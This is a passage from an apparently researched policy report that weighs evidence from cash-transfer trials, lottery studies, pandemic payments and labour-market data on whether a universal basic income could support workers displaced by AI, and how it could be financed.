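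Even that is uncertain, because the committee's higher figures for permanent changes come mostly from studies of the earned income tax credit, many of them about the 1990s. Three working papers on the child credit before 2021 found elasticities of only 0.07 to 0.50 among unmarried mothers, no higher than those from 2021. Part of the gap in the table may therefore come from comparing different credits in different decades. According to a commentary in The Fulcrum, Canada's permanent child benefit has caused little loss of employment among parents.

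The 1.5 million figure also has limited relevance to a UBI. Landry shows that the same model would predict almost as many parents leaving work if Congress abolished the child credit, because they would lose the same reward for working. A UBI would remove that reward only if it replaced the existing credits, in which case the dispute over elasticities would matter a great deal.

### Twelve years of payments in Kenya

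*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports on a trial in rural Kenya that comes closest to isolating the effect of promising payments for many years. The researchers randomly divided 295 villages into four groups. In 44 villages, the charity GiveDirectly promised every adult about $0.75 a day for twelve years. In 80 villages, adults got the same daily amount for two years, and in 71 they each got a lump sum of about $500. The other 100 villages received nothing. Two of the researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly.

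The researchers surveyed households about two years after payments began, when adults in all three paid groups had received roughly the same total. Only those in the twelve-year villages expected another ten years of money, so any difference between the twelve-year and two-year villages should come from what people expected.

Total hours of work did not change significantly in any of the groups, even in the twelve-year villages, where a larger lifetime income should have reduced work if it has that effect. People in those villages spent fewer hours working for wages, mostly on farms, and more hours running small businesses. The number of non-farm businesses rose by 25 per cent and their net revenues nearly doubled. The effects on business were smaller in the two-year villages, though the difference between the two-year and twelve-year villages was only borderline significant.

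Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a model in which a business needs a large initial investment, such as the stock for a shop. A family with two years of payments may save enough only as the money runs out, while a family with twelve years of payments knows it can keep the shop supplied. Savings club contributions fit this account. Members of these clubs pay into a common pot and take turns receiving it, and people in the twelve-year villages paid in far more than the others. A lump sum can cover the initial investment right away, and its effects on business were at least as large as those of the twelve-year promise.

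Consumption also didn't match the simple permanent-income prediction. It rose by about 5 per cent in the twelve-year villages, less than in either of the other paid groups, although the differences could be due to chance. People who expected the most money were apparently saving and investing more of it.

Depression fell in all three groups, but the lump sum reduced it by about half as much as the twelve-year payments. The promise of future money may be reassuring. However, people with lump sums had also received nothing for many months, and some had put their money into risky businesses, which may also explain the difference. On average, recipients in the twelve-year villages felt less in control of their lives than people in villages that received no payments, a result the researchers call puzzling.

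*Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) found modest reductions in hunger, sickness and depression, but recipients lost the extra income they had earned from new businesses before the pandemic. The survey coincided with the lean season before harvest, which may have contributed. J-PAL's *The Effects Of A Universal Basic Income In Kenya* reports that the twelve-year payments had the most durable effects.

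These villages differ greatly from a rich country after AI displacement. In the first survey, 85 per cent of households had gone hungry at least once in the past year, and many people had a use for a small amount of capital. An unemployed accountant in Sydney may have no similar use for it. The trial still shows that promising people long-term payments does not necessarily reduce how much they work and can change how they plan.

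### Longer payments in rich countries

None of the ten basic income experiments that Rizvi and colleagues reviewed lasted more than five years. A newer experiment, run by the American organisation OpenResearch, paid 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020. A control group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and her co-authors reported in 2024 that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group. Not counting the payments, recipients' income was about $1,500 a year lower, or 13 cents less for each dollar they received above the control group's payment.

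If recipients were spreading the money over their lives, they would respond more to a permanent payment than to a temporary one. Applying Metcalf's multipliers for a thirty-year horizon raises the 13-cent response to 31 cents at a 20 per cent discount rate and 50 cents at 10 per cent. If recipients were responding to each month's money as it came, 13 cents would be about right for a permanent payment too.

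Lottery winners help to show how a permanent payment affects work, because a big prize makes people richer for life without changing what an extra hour of work pays. Guido Imbens and his co-authors studied Massachusetts winners whose prizes came in twenty yearly instalments, much like a long basic income. The winners' earnings fell by about 11 cents for each dollar of prize money. David Cesarini and his co-authors studied Swedish winners and estimated that lifetime earnings fall by 17 cents per dollar for someone who wins at 20 and 4 cents for someone who wins at 60. Mikhail Golosov and his co-authors used American tax records and found a much larger fall in household earnings, about 50 cents for each dollar of unearned income.

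If people earn 11 cents less for each dollar they receive, a permanent payment of $500 a month would reduce a person's earnings by $660 a year. At 50 cents, the reduction would be $3,000. For a worker on $25 an hour, those amounts equal about half an hour and a little over two hours of work a week. Neither effect would be large enough to make people leave work en masse, but the larger one would noticeably reduce the wages a government could tax.

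The evidence on lasting mental health gains is less encouraging. In the OpenResearch trial, Sarah Miller and her co-authors found that stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but the improvement had gone by the second, when the researchers could rule out even small gains in mental health. The approaching end of the payments probably doesn't explain this, since recipients still had at least a year of payments left. They may have got used to the money, and inflation was reducing what $1,000 would buy. Irish artists, by contrast, were still less anxious and depressed than their control group after two years.

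Alaska's dividend has lasted far longer than any trial. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states where employment had followed a similar trend before the dividend began in 1982. They found no effect on the share of Alaskans who had jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that residents' spending created jobs in shops and services, which made up for people who chose to work less.

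This is the best evidence that a permanent, universal payment need not lower employment across a whole economy. But the payment averaged about $133 a month per person, and if the extra local spending kept employment up, the result depends on employers wanting more human workers when demand rises.

### Responses that take years

A lasting payment also lets people make decisions that make little sense with six months of money, such as training for a new occupation, which may take displaced workers years. Rizvi and colleagues found that teenagers whose families received a basic income were more likely to stay in school past the compulsory age in four of the five studies that measured this. Vivalt and colleagues found no significant increase in education among recipients overall, though younger ones may have studied more. Neither result shows whether a 45-year-old would retrain if the payment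 were guaranteed for life.

Older workers might retire early. The Massachusetts winners who reduced their earnings most were between 55 and 65, and the late losses in Seattle and Denver came at similar ages. A trial that ends after three years will miss most of this response unless it enrols many people close to retirement.

People may also move, since a payment that follows them lets them leave an expensive city or a bad relationship. The Kenyan researchers paid each adult separately partly for this reason. So far they have instead measured movement into the villages. The number of households grew in the twelve-year and lump-sum villages but not in the two-year ones, although newcomers did not qualify for payments. The researchers suspect that people moved because they expected the growing villages to prosper.

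Such movement can raise the price of land, and landlords could then capture part of a permanent payment through higher rents. Kenyan recipients in all three groups reported that their land had gained more in value than they had received in total. Few people there sell land, so these figures are owners' guesses, not market prices. Improvements to buildings explain only a small part of the reported increase.

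A lifelong income could also affect whether people have children. Sarah Cowan and Kiara Wyndham Douds found that larger dividends in Alaska led to more births over the next few years. Some parents may only have had a planned child sooner, which would leave the eventual size of their families unchanged.

Changes in social norms are the hardest to measure. If people work partly because their neighbours expect it, a permanent payment to everyone could weaken that expectation over time. The Seattle-Denver researchers asked participants about their attitudes to work, and Price and Song found almost no difference between those with the guarantee and those without. Men with the guarantee were slightly more likely to agree that a household head who turns down full-time work loses his family's respect. But most of their neighbours were still working as before, and the men answered these questions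 less than a year after enrolment, on average.

The Kenyan trial should eventually provide a better test, because it pays whole villages. GiveDirectly told 15- to 17-year-olds in the twelve-year villages that their own payments would begin when they turned 18. The oldest of them will have received a basic income for most of their twenties when the payments end in 2030.

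## Income without a job to return to

Three-quarters of the Americans who left unemployment benefits in May 2020 went back to their old employer. The $600 supplement helped them through a temporary layoff. A translator whose clients have switched to AI would need money to live on while she trains for another occupation, or permanently if she can't find one. The good effects that researchers measured in 2020 and 2021 might not apply to her, because so many of the people they studied had reason to expect their jobs back.

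### How the two kinds of job loss differ

In April 2020 a barman out of work didn't have to explain why. AI displacement is harder to recognise. A graduate who sends out a hundred applications and gets no interviews can't tell whether employers are using AI instead, hiring is slow everywhere or her applications are weak, and she may well blame herself.

The people affected also differ. Judging by the median replacement rate, the typical American on the $600 weekly supplement in 2020 had earned about $630 a week, and most recipients had more money than when they were working. AI can do much of the work in some badly paid jobs, such as customer service, but also in well-paid ones, such as software development. A UBI of $1,000 a month would replace 12 per cent of the pay of a programmer who had earned $2,000 a week, and she might soon struggle to pay her mortgage.

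Lockdown, however, often kept people with free time in 2020 from going to the gym, volunteering in person or seeing their friends. People displaced by AI could do all of these, so they may get more out of their free time.

| | Job loss in 2020 | AI displacement | Money would probably help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the old job | Common | Unlikely where AI has taken over the work | Less than in 2020 |
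| Cause | Obvious and shared | Hard for one person to identify | Less |
| Duration | Mostly months | Possibly permanent for an occupation | Less |
| People affected | Mostly low-paid, many in face-to-face work | So far mainly young people seeking work such as programming or customer service | Less for anyone who had earned a lot |
| Free time | Restricted by lockdown | Unrestricted | More |

People who lost their jobs in the pandemic may have recovered unusually well. *Job Loss Due to COVID-19* (Arena, Collins and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 374 Australians who had recently lost work, first in June and July 2020 and again six months later. The share with moderately severe or severe symptoms of depression fell from 40 to 22 per cent. By then 69 per cent had found work, but they did not improve significantly more than the rest. Arena and colleagues suggest that people coped because job loss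 was common, beyond their control and apparently temporary. They think the Coronavirus Supplement probably helped too, though they didn't ask who received it.

Only 39 per cent of the participants answered the second survey. They had also signed up to test a mental health app, which people tend to do when they feel bad, and many would have felt better six months later anyway. The study also does not rule out that finding a job helped. The estimated benefit was 0.9 points on a 27-point depression scale, with a margin of error of about two points either way, so the true benefit could have been nearly three points.

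The long-term JobSeeker recipients in the e61 Institute's study had no job to return to, yet they gained the most from the supplement. This is the best pandemic evidence that money helps people in that position, though some of the gain may have come from relaxed job-search requirements or from unemployment suddenly being common. AI would make unemployment common only if it displaced many people at once.

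### How much displacement there had been by late 2026

By the end of 2026 AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts unemployment at 4.0 per cent in November, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier. Employers announced 692,510 job cuts from January to November, 41 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), a monthly count by a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs.

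Employers attributed 142,393 of those cuts to AI, the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN reports in *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That is 160 per cent more than a year earlier, but less than 0.1 per cent of the roughly 165 million Americans in work. The count is also a poor measure of displacement, because a firm may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway and doesn't announce the jobs it leaves unfilled.

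Most displacement may happen through reduced hiring rather than layoffs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering at least 3.5 million employees a month, to compare employment in June 2026 with November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10 per cent in the others. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the others. Most of this gap came from employers hiring fewer young people, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

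The employment gap for young workers has kept widening since interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Both facts point to AI as a cause. But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. A summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), says the researchers cannot yet say definitively whether AI is responsible.

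Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in government survey data and didn't find it. Recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 was not significantly higher than in earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly relative to older graduates' unemployment. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made no difference. Both results could be right, since a graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a café is employed, but not in an exposed occupation.

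The European evidence is no clearer. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), youth unemployment in the euro area was 15.1 per cent in early 2026, 0.6 percentage points above its 2023 average, but the European Central Bank says the pattern can't yet be attributed to AI.

### What the null results can rule out

Most studies of whole occupations find no clear effect of AI on employment. One of the latest, an October 2026 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, found no clear link, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Such results can mean that AI has displaced almost nobody, or that the data are too imprecise to detect displacement.

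*How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) estimates how much displacement such results could have missed. American workers report using generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 per cent of their working hours and saving 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of their total working hours as a result. An hour of work with AI therefore saves about 0.36 hours, or 22 minutes. If employers cut jobs in proportion to the time saved, an occupation whose workers used AI for 10 per cent of their hours would lose about 3.6 per cent of its jobs.

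They then repeated the Budget Lab's comparison using government survey data. Employment had grown about 1 per cent more in the more exposed occupations than in the others, with a margin of error from 5 per cent less to 8 per cent more. If it had actually grown 5 per cent less, each hour of AI use would have removed 0.39 hours of employment. That is more than the 0.36 hours that each hour of use saved, so the data can't rule out that employers converted all the saved time into lost jobs. In a second comparison, the equivalent figures were 0.45 hours removed and 0.35 saved. Neither result is evidence that displacement occurred, because the same data are also compatible with no displacement.

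The margin between 0.39 and 0.36 is small, and it depends on assumptions, including that employment responds to AI use in the same way in every occupation. Meng and Chen also made several choices about method after seeing results. In an earlier version, one variant of the calculation ruled out full conversion, but it no longer did when they ran many more simulations.

Even if all the time AI saves were converted into job cuts, the losses would be small next to the pandemic's. A saving of 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of all working hours equals 2.3 to 3.6 million American jobs, while 18 per cent of the labour force was on unemployment benefits in early May 2020. However, the estimate of hours saved comes from workers' survey answers about their own time, so it excludes any work that AI now does without a worker involved. Actual displacement could therefore be higher.

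Later data may settle the matter. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) finds no fall in industry payrolls linked to AI exposure through early 2026, but notes that a slowly spreading technology would look the same at this stage as one with no effect. If AI is spreading slowly, hiring of newcomers should fall first. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects low hiring and low firing to continue for another year.

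If AI has reduced employment mainly by slowing hiring, many of the people it has harmed so far never lost a job. A 23-year-old who can't get a first job as a programmer has no former employer to recall her and no lost wage for a benefit to replace. The pandemic studies provide little evidence about people like her, since many of the largest payments required past earnings or a layoff.

### What people lose besides pay

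Pandemic payments ended too soon to show how people would live with an income and no prospect of work. In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026) therefore looked at groups that already live without ordinary jobs, including unemployed people, retirees, lottery winners and financially dependent spouses. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops AI.

Researchers have concluded that losing a job against one's will does harm beyond the loss of income. The most convincing evidence comes from studies of mass layoffs and plant closures, because a factory that shuts down dismisses healthy and unhealthy workers alike. In Denmark, workers who lost their jobs in plant closures were 79 per cent more likely to die in the year of the closure than similar workers who kept theirs, and still 11 per cent more likely twenty years later. The absolute risk was small, since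 few people of working age die in any year. But the deaths occurred despite Denmark's generous welfare state, and they included suicides and deaths from alcohol-related disease.

Unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, but some studies find that their mood from hour to hour is about the same, because they spend less time on work they dislike. German researchers found that people remained less satisfied for at least five years after returning to work, although an American study using the same methods casts doubt on any lasting effect.

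Psychologists disagree about why job loss hurts. Marie Jahoda argued that a job provides five things besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with other people, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. If she was right, a UBI would replace the wage but not the other five. David Fryer thought the money mattered most, because people who are short of it can't plan or control their lives.

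Creed and Macintyre tested the two theories on unemployed Australians. Financial strain was the best predictor of how people felt, which supports Fryer's theory. Status, daily structure and common purpose also predicted it, but social contact and regular activity did not. They surveyed people only once, so some may have reported more financial strain because they were already depressed.

Other research also suggests that social contact matters less than Jahoda thought. In Europe, unemployed people see their friends and family at least as often as others do. They do quit clubs and give up expensive outings, but apparently because they can't afford them.

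### Retirement and choice

Retirees also live without work, and more than 90 per cent of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people through retirement, about 70 per cent felt much the same afterwards, 25 per cent felt worse for a while and then recovered, and 5 per cent felt steadily better. The study included only people who lived at least eight years into retirement, so it probably left out some of the sickest.

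Chan and colleagues think the main difference between retirees and unemployed people is choice. Between 20 and 30 per cent of retirees feel that an employer, an illness or something else forced them to stop working. These retirees report worse mental and physical health than voluntary retirees, even after researchers adjust for income and earlier health. The same pattern appears among mothers. In one study, those who stayed at home but wanted a job fared worse than any other group, including those who had a job but wanted to be at home.

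Most people keep working even when they receive enough money to stop. Between 85 and 89 per cent of lottery winners in several American and Swedish studies kept working, although average prizes ranged from nearly $400,000 to $7.2 million. Many Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave or cut their hours instead of quitting.

Many retirees have a secure income but also replace part of what work gave them, so their experience doesn't show that income alone is enough. Retirees who volunteer tend to be healthier and more satisfied than those who don't, and the difference appears with as little as one hour a week. Healthy people are also more able to volunteer, so volunteering itself may explain only part of the difference. If it explains much of the difference, people displaced by AI might need far less than a full-time job to feel useful.

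Chan and colleagues call payments such as a UBI "valuable but highly insufficient" because money doesn't replace the other benefits of work or remove the stigma of being without a job, and it may leave people dependent on whoever pays. Their example of dependence is women who gave up paid work to raise children. After a divorce past the age of 50, women's standard of living falls by 45 per cent on average, and men's by 21 per cent.

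The last argument is weaker than the others because a UBI would go to each individual, so a dependent wife would have her own money. Chan and colleagues cite research finding that financial independence helped women leave unhappy marriages. Recipients would still risk depending on the state, which can cut their payments. When Gulf governments reduced subsidies after oil prices fell, some repressed the protests that followed.

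Their verdict on UBI also goes further than their evidence. They left out studies of basic income, partly because most participants in those studies work. Most of the unemployed people they describe had lost much of their income, kept looking for work and lived among people who had jobs. Of the groups they cover, retirees are the most like people on a permanent transfer, since a pension is secure and doesn't require them to look for work. Retirees do well, but they are also at an age when people aren't expected to work.

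### Stigma and poverty

Several studies in the review support a more hopeful view that most of the harm comes from stigma and poverty, which policy can change. The most striking studies follow people who were unemployed until they reached retirement age. In Germany, their life satisfaction rose significantly when they became pensioners, although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A study of several European countries found that depression fell by 23 per cent when unemployed people passed the early retirement age.

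Retirement didn't give these people a daily structure or a common purpose, so lacking them can't have caused all of their unhappiness. Chan and colleagues credit the change in status, from someone who ought to be working to someone who has earned a rest. But retirement also frees people from job applications, rejections and meetings at the benefit office. A UBI would remove the duty to look for work, but it might not bring the respect that a pension does.

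Unemployment also hurts less where it is common. A British study found that losing a job did less damage to people whose partner was also out of work, or who lived in regions where many others of their sex were unemployed. This is surprising if people care only about money and finding another job, because both are harder to get in those circumstances. A review of 29 studies also found that unemployment does more harm in countries where people feel more strongly that everyone should work.

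If AI displaced half the workforce, being out of work might carry little shame. But Chan and colleagues note that job loss raises the risk of death more in places where unemployment is high. Employed people there can also be less happy, perhaps because they fear losing their jobs.

The evidence that poverty harms people who lose their jobs is at least as strong. Plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones. Having savings reduced the effect in the United States but not in Europe, presumably because European governments supported everyone. The gap between the continents may also reflect different attitudes to work and the fact that many Americans lose their health insurance with their job. Comparisons between US states avoid some of these problems, and they show that unemployment harms health less and raises the risk of suicide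 less where benefits are more generous.

Money would therefore help displaced workers a lot in a country with weak benefits, and less in one like Denmark, where the remaining harm has other causes. Stigma is harder for a government to remove, and would probably persist if AI displaced some people while most of their neighbours kept working, as seems to be happening to young programmers now.

### Whether it matters if people stop looking for work

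Suppose ten people apply for one job, and one withdraws after starting to receive a UBI. The employer hires one of the other nine, so employment is unchanged. Economists call it job rationing when there are too few jobs for everyone who wants one, however hard they look. If one person then stops looking, the main effect is that somebody else gets a job.

A simple model shows how much this depends on the number of people competing for each job. Each jobseeker applies for one randomly chosen vacancy, and every employer with at least one applicant hires somebody. If there are *s* jobseekers for each vacancy, the share of vacancies filled is approximately 1 − e^(−*s*). The table shows what happens if a fifth of the jobseekers stop looking.

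| Seekers per vacancy | Vacancies filled at first | Vacancies filled afterwards | Fall in hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 33% | 16% |
| 1 | 63% | 55% | 13% |
| 2 | 86% | 80% | 8% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Less than 0.1% |

Real jobseekers apply for more than one job, so the model overstates how many vacancies go unfilled. Its pattern is still realistic, in that nearly everyone who stops looking when workers are scarce leaves a job empty for longer, but hardly anyone does when jobs are scarce.

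The United States had far fewer than ten job seekers per vacancy in late 2026. With 6.9 million people unemployed, a ratio of ten would have meant only 690,000 vacancies, compared with 9.6 million in May 2021. A UBI that discouraged job search would have reduced employment in the late 2026 economy. The rationing argument applies to a future in which AI has removed a large share of jobs.

Even then, the number of jobs can change. If fewer people apply, employers may have to offer higher wages, and some will respond by creating fewer jobs or by using AI instead. They have little time to do this during a recession, but under a permanent UBI they would have years. One person leaving the workforce might then reduce total employment by a fraction of a job, even with many others looking for work.

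If jobs are rationed and there are only 70 for 100 people, a benefit with job-search duties makes the 30 without one keep applying. A UBI would let those who least want to work leave the jobs to those who most want them, and the research on choice suggests that this would prevent a lot of misery. But too few people may volunteer. If people behaved like the lottery winners, only 11 to 15 of the 100 would choose to stop working, leaving at least 15 out of work against their will. The number choosing to stop could be higher once not working became normal, or lower because a UBI would be far smaller than most of those prizes.

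### Work that still needs people

If AI takes over some occupations and not others, there can be ten applicants for each job in one field and none in another. A hospital that is short of nurses can't fill those jobs with unemployed copywriters. Everyone would receive the UBI, including nurses, and some nurses would work less despite the shortage.

Based on estimates from lottery winners, $1,000 a month for life would cut the 40-hour week of someone earning $25 an hour by one to nearly five hours. A hospital with 1,000 full-time nurses at that wage would lose as many working hours as 25 to 115 of them provide. A displaced copywriter would need years of training to replace one of those nurses, and not every copywriter would be willing or able to do it.

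The hospital could raise pay, which would persuade some nurses to work more and other people to train as nurses. Many advocates of a UBI would welcome this, because it would let people refuse bad jobs and force employers to improve them. Patients or taxpayers would pay for the raises. If AI could do all the nursing too, nobody would need to replace the missing hours. Until then, how much work a society can do without depends on which jobs people leave as well as how many jobs AI has taken.

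## Cost, prices and who pays

The pandemic showed that rich countries can send out very large sums quickly. Because governments borrowed most of the money they paid out in 2020 and 2021, the pandemic did not test whether they could keep raising the taxes that a permanent payment needs.

AEI's *Small Dollar Demonstration Projects Can't Hide Guaranteed Income Program Cost* (2024) treats the three rounds of American stimulus checks as a single programme that cost $859 billion over about a year and paid a typical family of four $11,400, or $950 a month. A permanent programme of that size would cost around $9 trillion over a decade.

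In Australia, JobKeeper cost A$88.8 billion, according to the national audit office (ANAO). Ziffer puts the cost of the Coronavirus Supplement at more than A$20 billion, so the two programs together cost about A$109 billion over roughly a year. A UBI set at the level of the unemployment benefit would cost more than twice as much, at A$240 billion a year, according to an estimate from about 2017.

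### Gross and net cost

The gross cost of a UBI is the sum of all the payments. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or around a tenth of GDP. The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in fiscal year 2025. About $2.7 trillion of that came from the individual income tax, so the extra money from doubling its revenue would not quite cover the payments.

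But most adults would also pay more tax, so much of the money would go back to the government. The net cost includes only what people gain after paying the new tax. Suppose the government takes 50 cents of each dollar of other income until it has recovered a person's whole payment.

| Other income | Payment | New tax | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| $8,000 | $12,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
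| $16,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| $24,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| $80,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |

*The Cost of Basic Income* (Widerquist, 2017) makes this calculation for the whole country, using 2015 incomes and adding $6,000 for each child. The gross cost was $3.415 trillion, but the net cost was only $539 billion, or 2.95 per cent of GDP. The average family that came out ahead had about two members and $27,000 of market income, and gained nearly $9,000. The method relies on average incomes within each bracket and misses some large families that would also gain, so the true net cost is probably somewhat higher.

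Widerquist calls the net cost the real cost and thinks the gross figure means very little. The net figure is the better guide to how much money would move from richer to poorer people, but it doesn't show how the new tax would affect the incentive to work. A cleaner earning $16,000 would lose 50 cents of each extra dollar to that tax, on top of the taxes she already pays. For her, this UBI would work just like the negative income tax in Seattle and Denver, which led adults to work fewer hours.

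The cleaner would do better under a lower tax rate on more people. A flat 20 per cent tax on about $16 trillion of income, roughly what Americans report on their tax returns, would raise $3.2 trillion. She would then pay $3,200, gain $8,800 and keep more of any extra earnings. Someone earning $60,000 would break even, and someone earning $150,000 would lose $18,000. More people would gain under this tax, so the net cost would be higher even though the gross cost was the same. A government can choose who pays, but it can't give everyone $12,000 without taxing somebody's extra income at a high rate.

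Cowan's estimate of A$170 billion to A$190 billion a year for Australia is also a net figure, but Cowan subtracts only the savings from cutting existing benefits, not the tax that recipients would pay back. The estimate therefore can't be compared with Widerquist's $539 billion, and it would be much smaller if Cowan had also subtracted that tax.

How much these taxes would reduce work and investment is uncertain. Weston (2026), in *Universal basic income in a financial equilibrium*, models a UBI that takes a share of everyone's wages and divides it equally. People work less as the share rises, unless each of them believes that working an extra hour will lead others to work even more, which hardly anyone in a country of millions would believe. Weston also describes a model by Daruich and Fernández that follows people through twenty stages of life. In it, the taxes leave later generations with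 less education, skill and capital, and this harm outweighs the value of a safety net for people who lose their jobs to automation.

### What the pandemic payments did to prices

The pandemic provides evidence about what happens when a government pays people without raising taxes. De Soyres, Santacreu and Young estimate in *Demand-Supply imbalance during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) that American fiscal stimulus added about 2.6 percentage points to inflation in the US and, through trade, 2.3 points in Canada and 0.6 points in Britain. People in other countries therefore bore part of the cost through higher prices.

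One study compared countries with more and less stimulus, measured as government spending above its pre-pandemic trend. As lockdowns eased, each 1 per cent rise in people's mobility came with a 0.19 per cent rise in purchases of goods in countries with no stimulus, and a 0.24 per cent rise where government spending was 6.7 per cent above trend. Industrial production did not respond to stimulus, so buyers were spending more money on about the same quantity of goods.

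The 2.6-point figure is a rough estimate based on correlations across countries. It covers all extra government spending, including help for businesses, so transfers to individuals probably account for only part of it. American prices rose by about 8 per cent in 2022, against a target of 2 per cent. If the estimate is right, stimulus explains somewhat less than half of the excess over the target.

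A 2.6 per cent increase in prices costs a person who spends $3,000 a month an extra $78 a month. An adult who received all three stimulus checks got $3,200, enough to cover that extra cost for more than three years. High earners, who received no checks, also paid the higher prices, as did people living on fixed pensions or cash savings. Inflation therefore acted partly as a tax, without a vote on who should pay it.

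Economists disagree about how much of the inflation surge to blame on demand. Dynan and Elmendorf, in *Fiscal policy and the pandemic-era surge in US inflation*, argue that policymakers expected supply to keep up with the extra spending, but it could not. They give supply shocks after the initial outbreak a smaller role. Dynan and Wilcox (2026), in *The COVID era inflation surge*, likewise attribute the American surge to excess demand when supply could not expand much.

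Bernanke and Blanchard (2025), in *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?*, find that most of the surge in inflation came from price increases that wages do not explain, such as jumps in energy prices. Tight labour markets contributed less, although their effects last longer. The labour market did tighten sharply, with job vacancies rising from less than one per unemployed worker in April 2021 to 1.9 a year later, the highest ratio on record, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics summary of the research. Lipińska, Martínez García and Schwartzman, in *Pandemic and War Inflation*, stress that the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine set off inflation in many countries at once, which American checks alone could not have done.

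These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If people with stimulus money try to buy cars while carmakers are short of chips, car prices jump. Bernanke and Blanchard's method attributes the jump to the shortage, even though extra demand helped cause the jump. Their working paper, Blanchard and Bernanke (2023), says that the sharp rise in commodity prices itself reflected strong demand. In early 2022, Americans' real spending on durable goods was 7.5 per cent above its pre-pandemic trend, according to the Chicago Fed, although the prices of those goods had risen sharply.

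A UBI funded by taxes would raise prices much less than one funded by borrowing. Karger and Rajan found that people living from one pay cheque to the next spent 60 cents of each dollar they received, while people who saved more spent 24 cents. If the government borrows a dollar and gives it to someone in the first group, spending rises by 60 cents. If it instead taxes the dollar from someone in the second group, spending rises by only 36 cents, because the taxpayer spends 24 cents less. The inflation of 2021 and 2022 is therefore a good argument against funding a UBI with debt, but a poor one against funding it with taxes.

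Some advocates have proposed financing transfers with debt. A World Economic Forum article (2017) describes a study estimating that paying every American adult $12,000 a year, financed by debt, would make the economy 12.6 to 13.1 per cent larger after eight years. The study assumed that people would go on working as before. Its result also requires businesses to have enough idle capacity to meet the new demand, which they did not have in 2021.

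### Cheap goods and scarce housing

If AI lets firms produce far more with the same resources, a government could hand out more money without raising prices overall. In 2021 the payments arrived while the pandemic was holding production back, so the pandemic evidence overstates the inflation that similar payments would cause in an economy where AI is raising output quickly.

Not everything would become cheap, though. AI can draft a contract for almost nothing, but it can't create land near the centre of Sydney. Suppose a woman spends half of a $1,000 payment on rent and half on other things. If AI cuts the cost of the other things to $250, but competition for housing raises her rent from $500 to $750, she still spends the whole $1,000 and is no better off. Inflation measured on her budget would be zero, which shows that an average is a poor guide to whether the payment is enough to live on.

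The effect on housing depends partly on policy. AI and robots might make building cheaper, and cities could allow more of it. Where construction can't expand, landlords would take part of the payment through higher rents.

One way to fund transfers is to tax land. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, point out that owners can't move land abroad, and that taxing it does little harm to production because its supply is fixed. But they also cite research finding that all natural resources account for less than 5 per cent of income. A $1,000 monthly payment to every American adult costs about a tenth of GDP, so even taxing away all resource income would cover less than half of the gross cost. A land tax could fund much more only if AI made land far more valuable relative to everything else.

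### A tax base that moves from wages to capital

The US federal government gets about a third of its revenue from payroll taxes, and much of the income tax also comes from wages. The tax on corporate profits brings in less than a tenth. If AI displaced workers, the government would lose revenue just as more people needed support.

An unmarried worker earning $60,000 a year generates about $14,000 in federal income and payroll taxes, including her employer's share. If an AI system costing $20,000 a year replaces her, her employer's profit rises by about $45,000, and the government collects about $9,400 of that at the 21 per cent corporate rate. It also taxes whatever profit the AI supplier reports. If competition forces the employer to pass the gain on to customers through lower prices, the employer has no extra profit to tax.

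Growiec and colleagues ask what would happen to these tax bases as AI improved. Their model has three inputs: human thinking, AI software, and physical capital, which includes robots and computer chips. Thinking, whether by humans or AI, needs physical capital to act on the world, and physical capital needs thinking to direct it, so neither can replace the other. The results depend on whether AI can replace human thinking completely.

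If some essential tasks still require people, human work becomes the scarce input as AI spreads. Workers move into those tasks, and in the long run labour keeps a stable share of income. A tax on wages would still raise money, although many people might lose their jobs or take pay cuts during the transition.

If AI can do every task, human work is no longer scarce. Neither is AI software, because a firm can copy it onto any suitable machine. Physical capital is still scarce, so in the model its share of income approaches 100 per cent. Similarly, in a city with unlimited drivers and few taxis, taxi owners would receive nearly all of each fare.

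| Tax that pays for the UBI | If some tasks still need people | If AI can do every task | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | Still raises money | Base disappears | Fails when people need it most |
| Use of AI models | Helps for a while | Base shrinks towards zero | Software becomes abundant |
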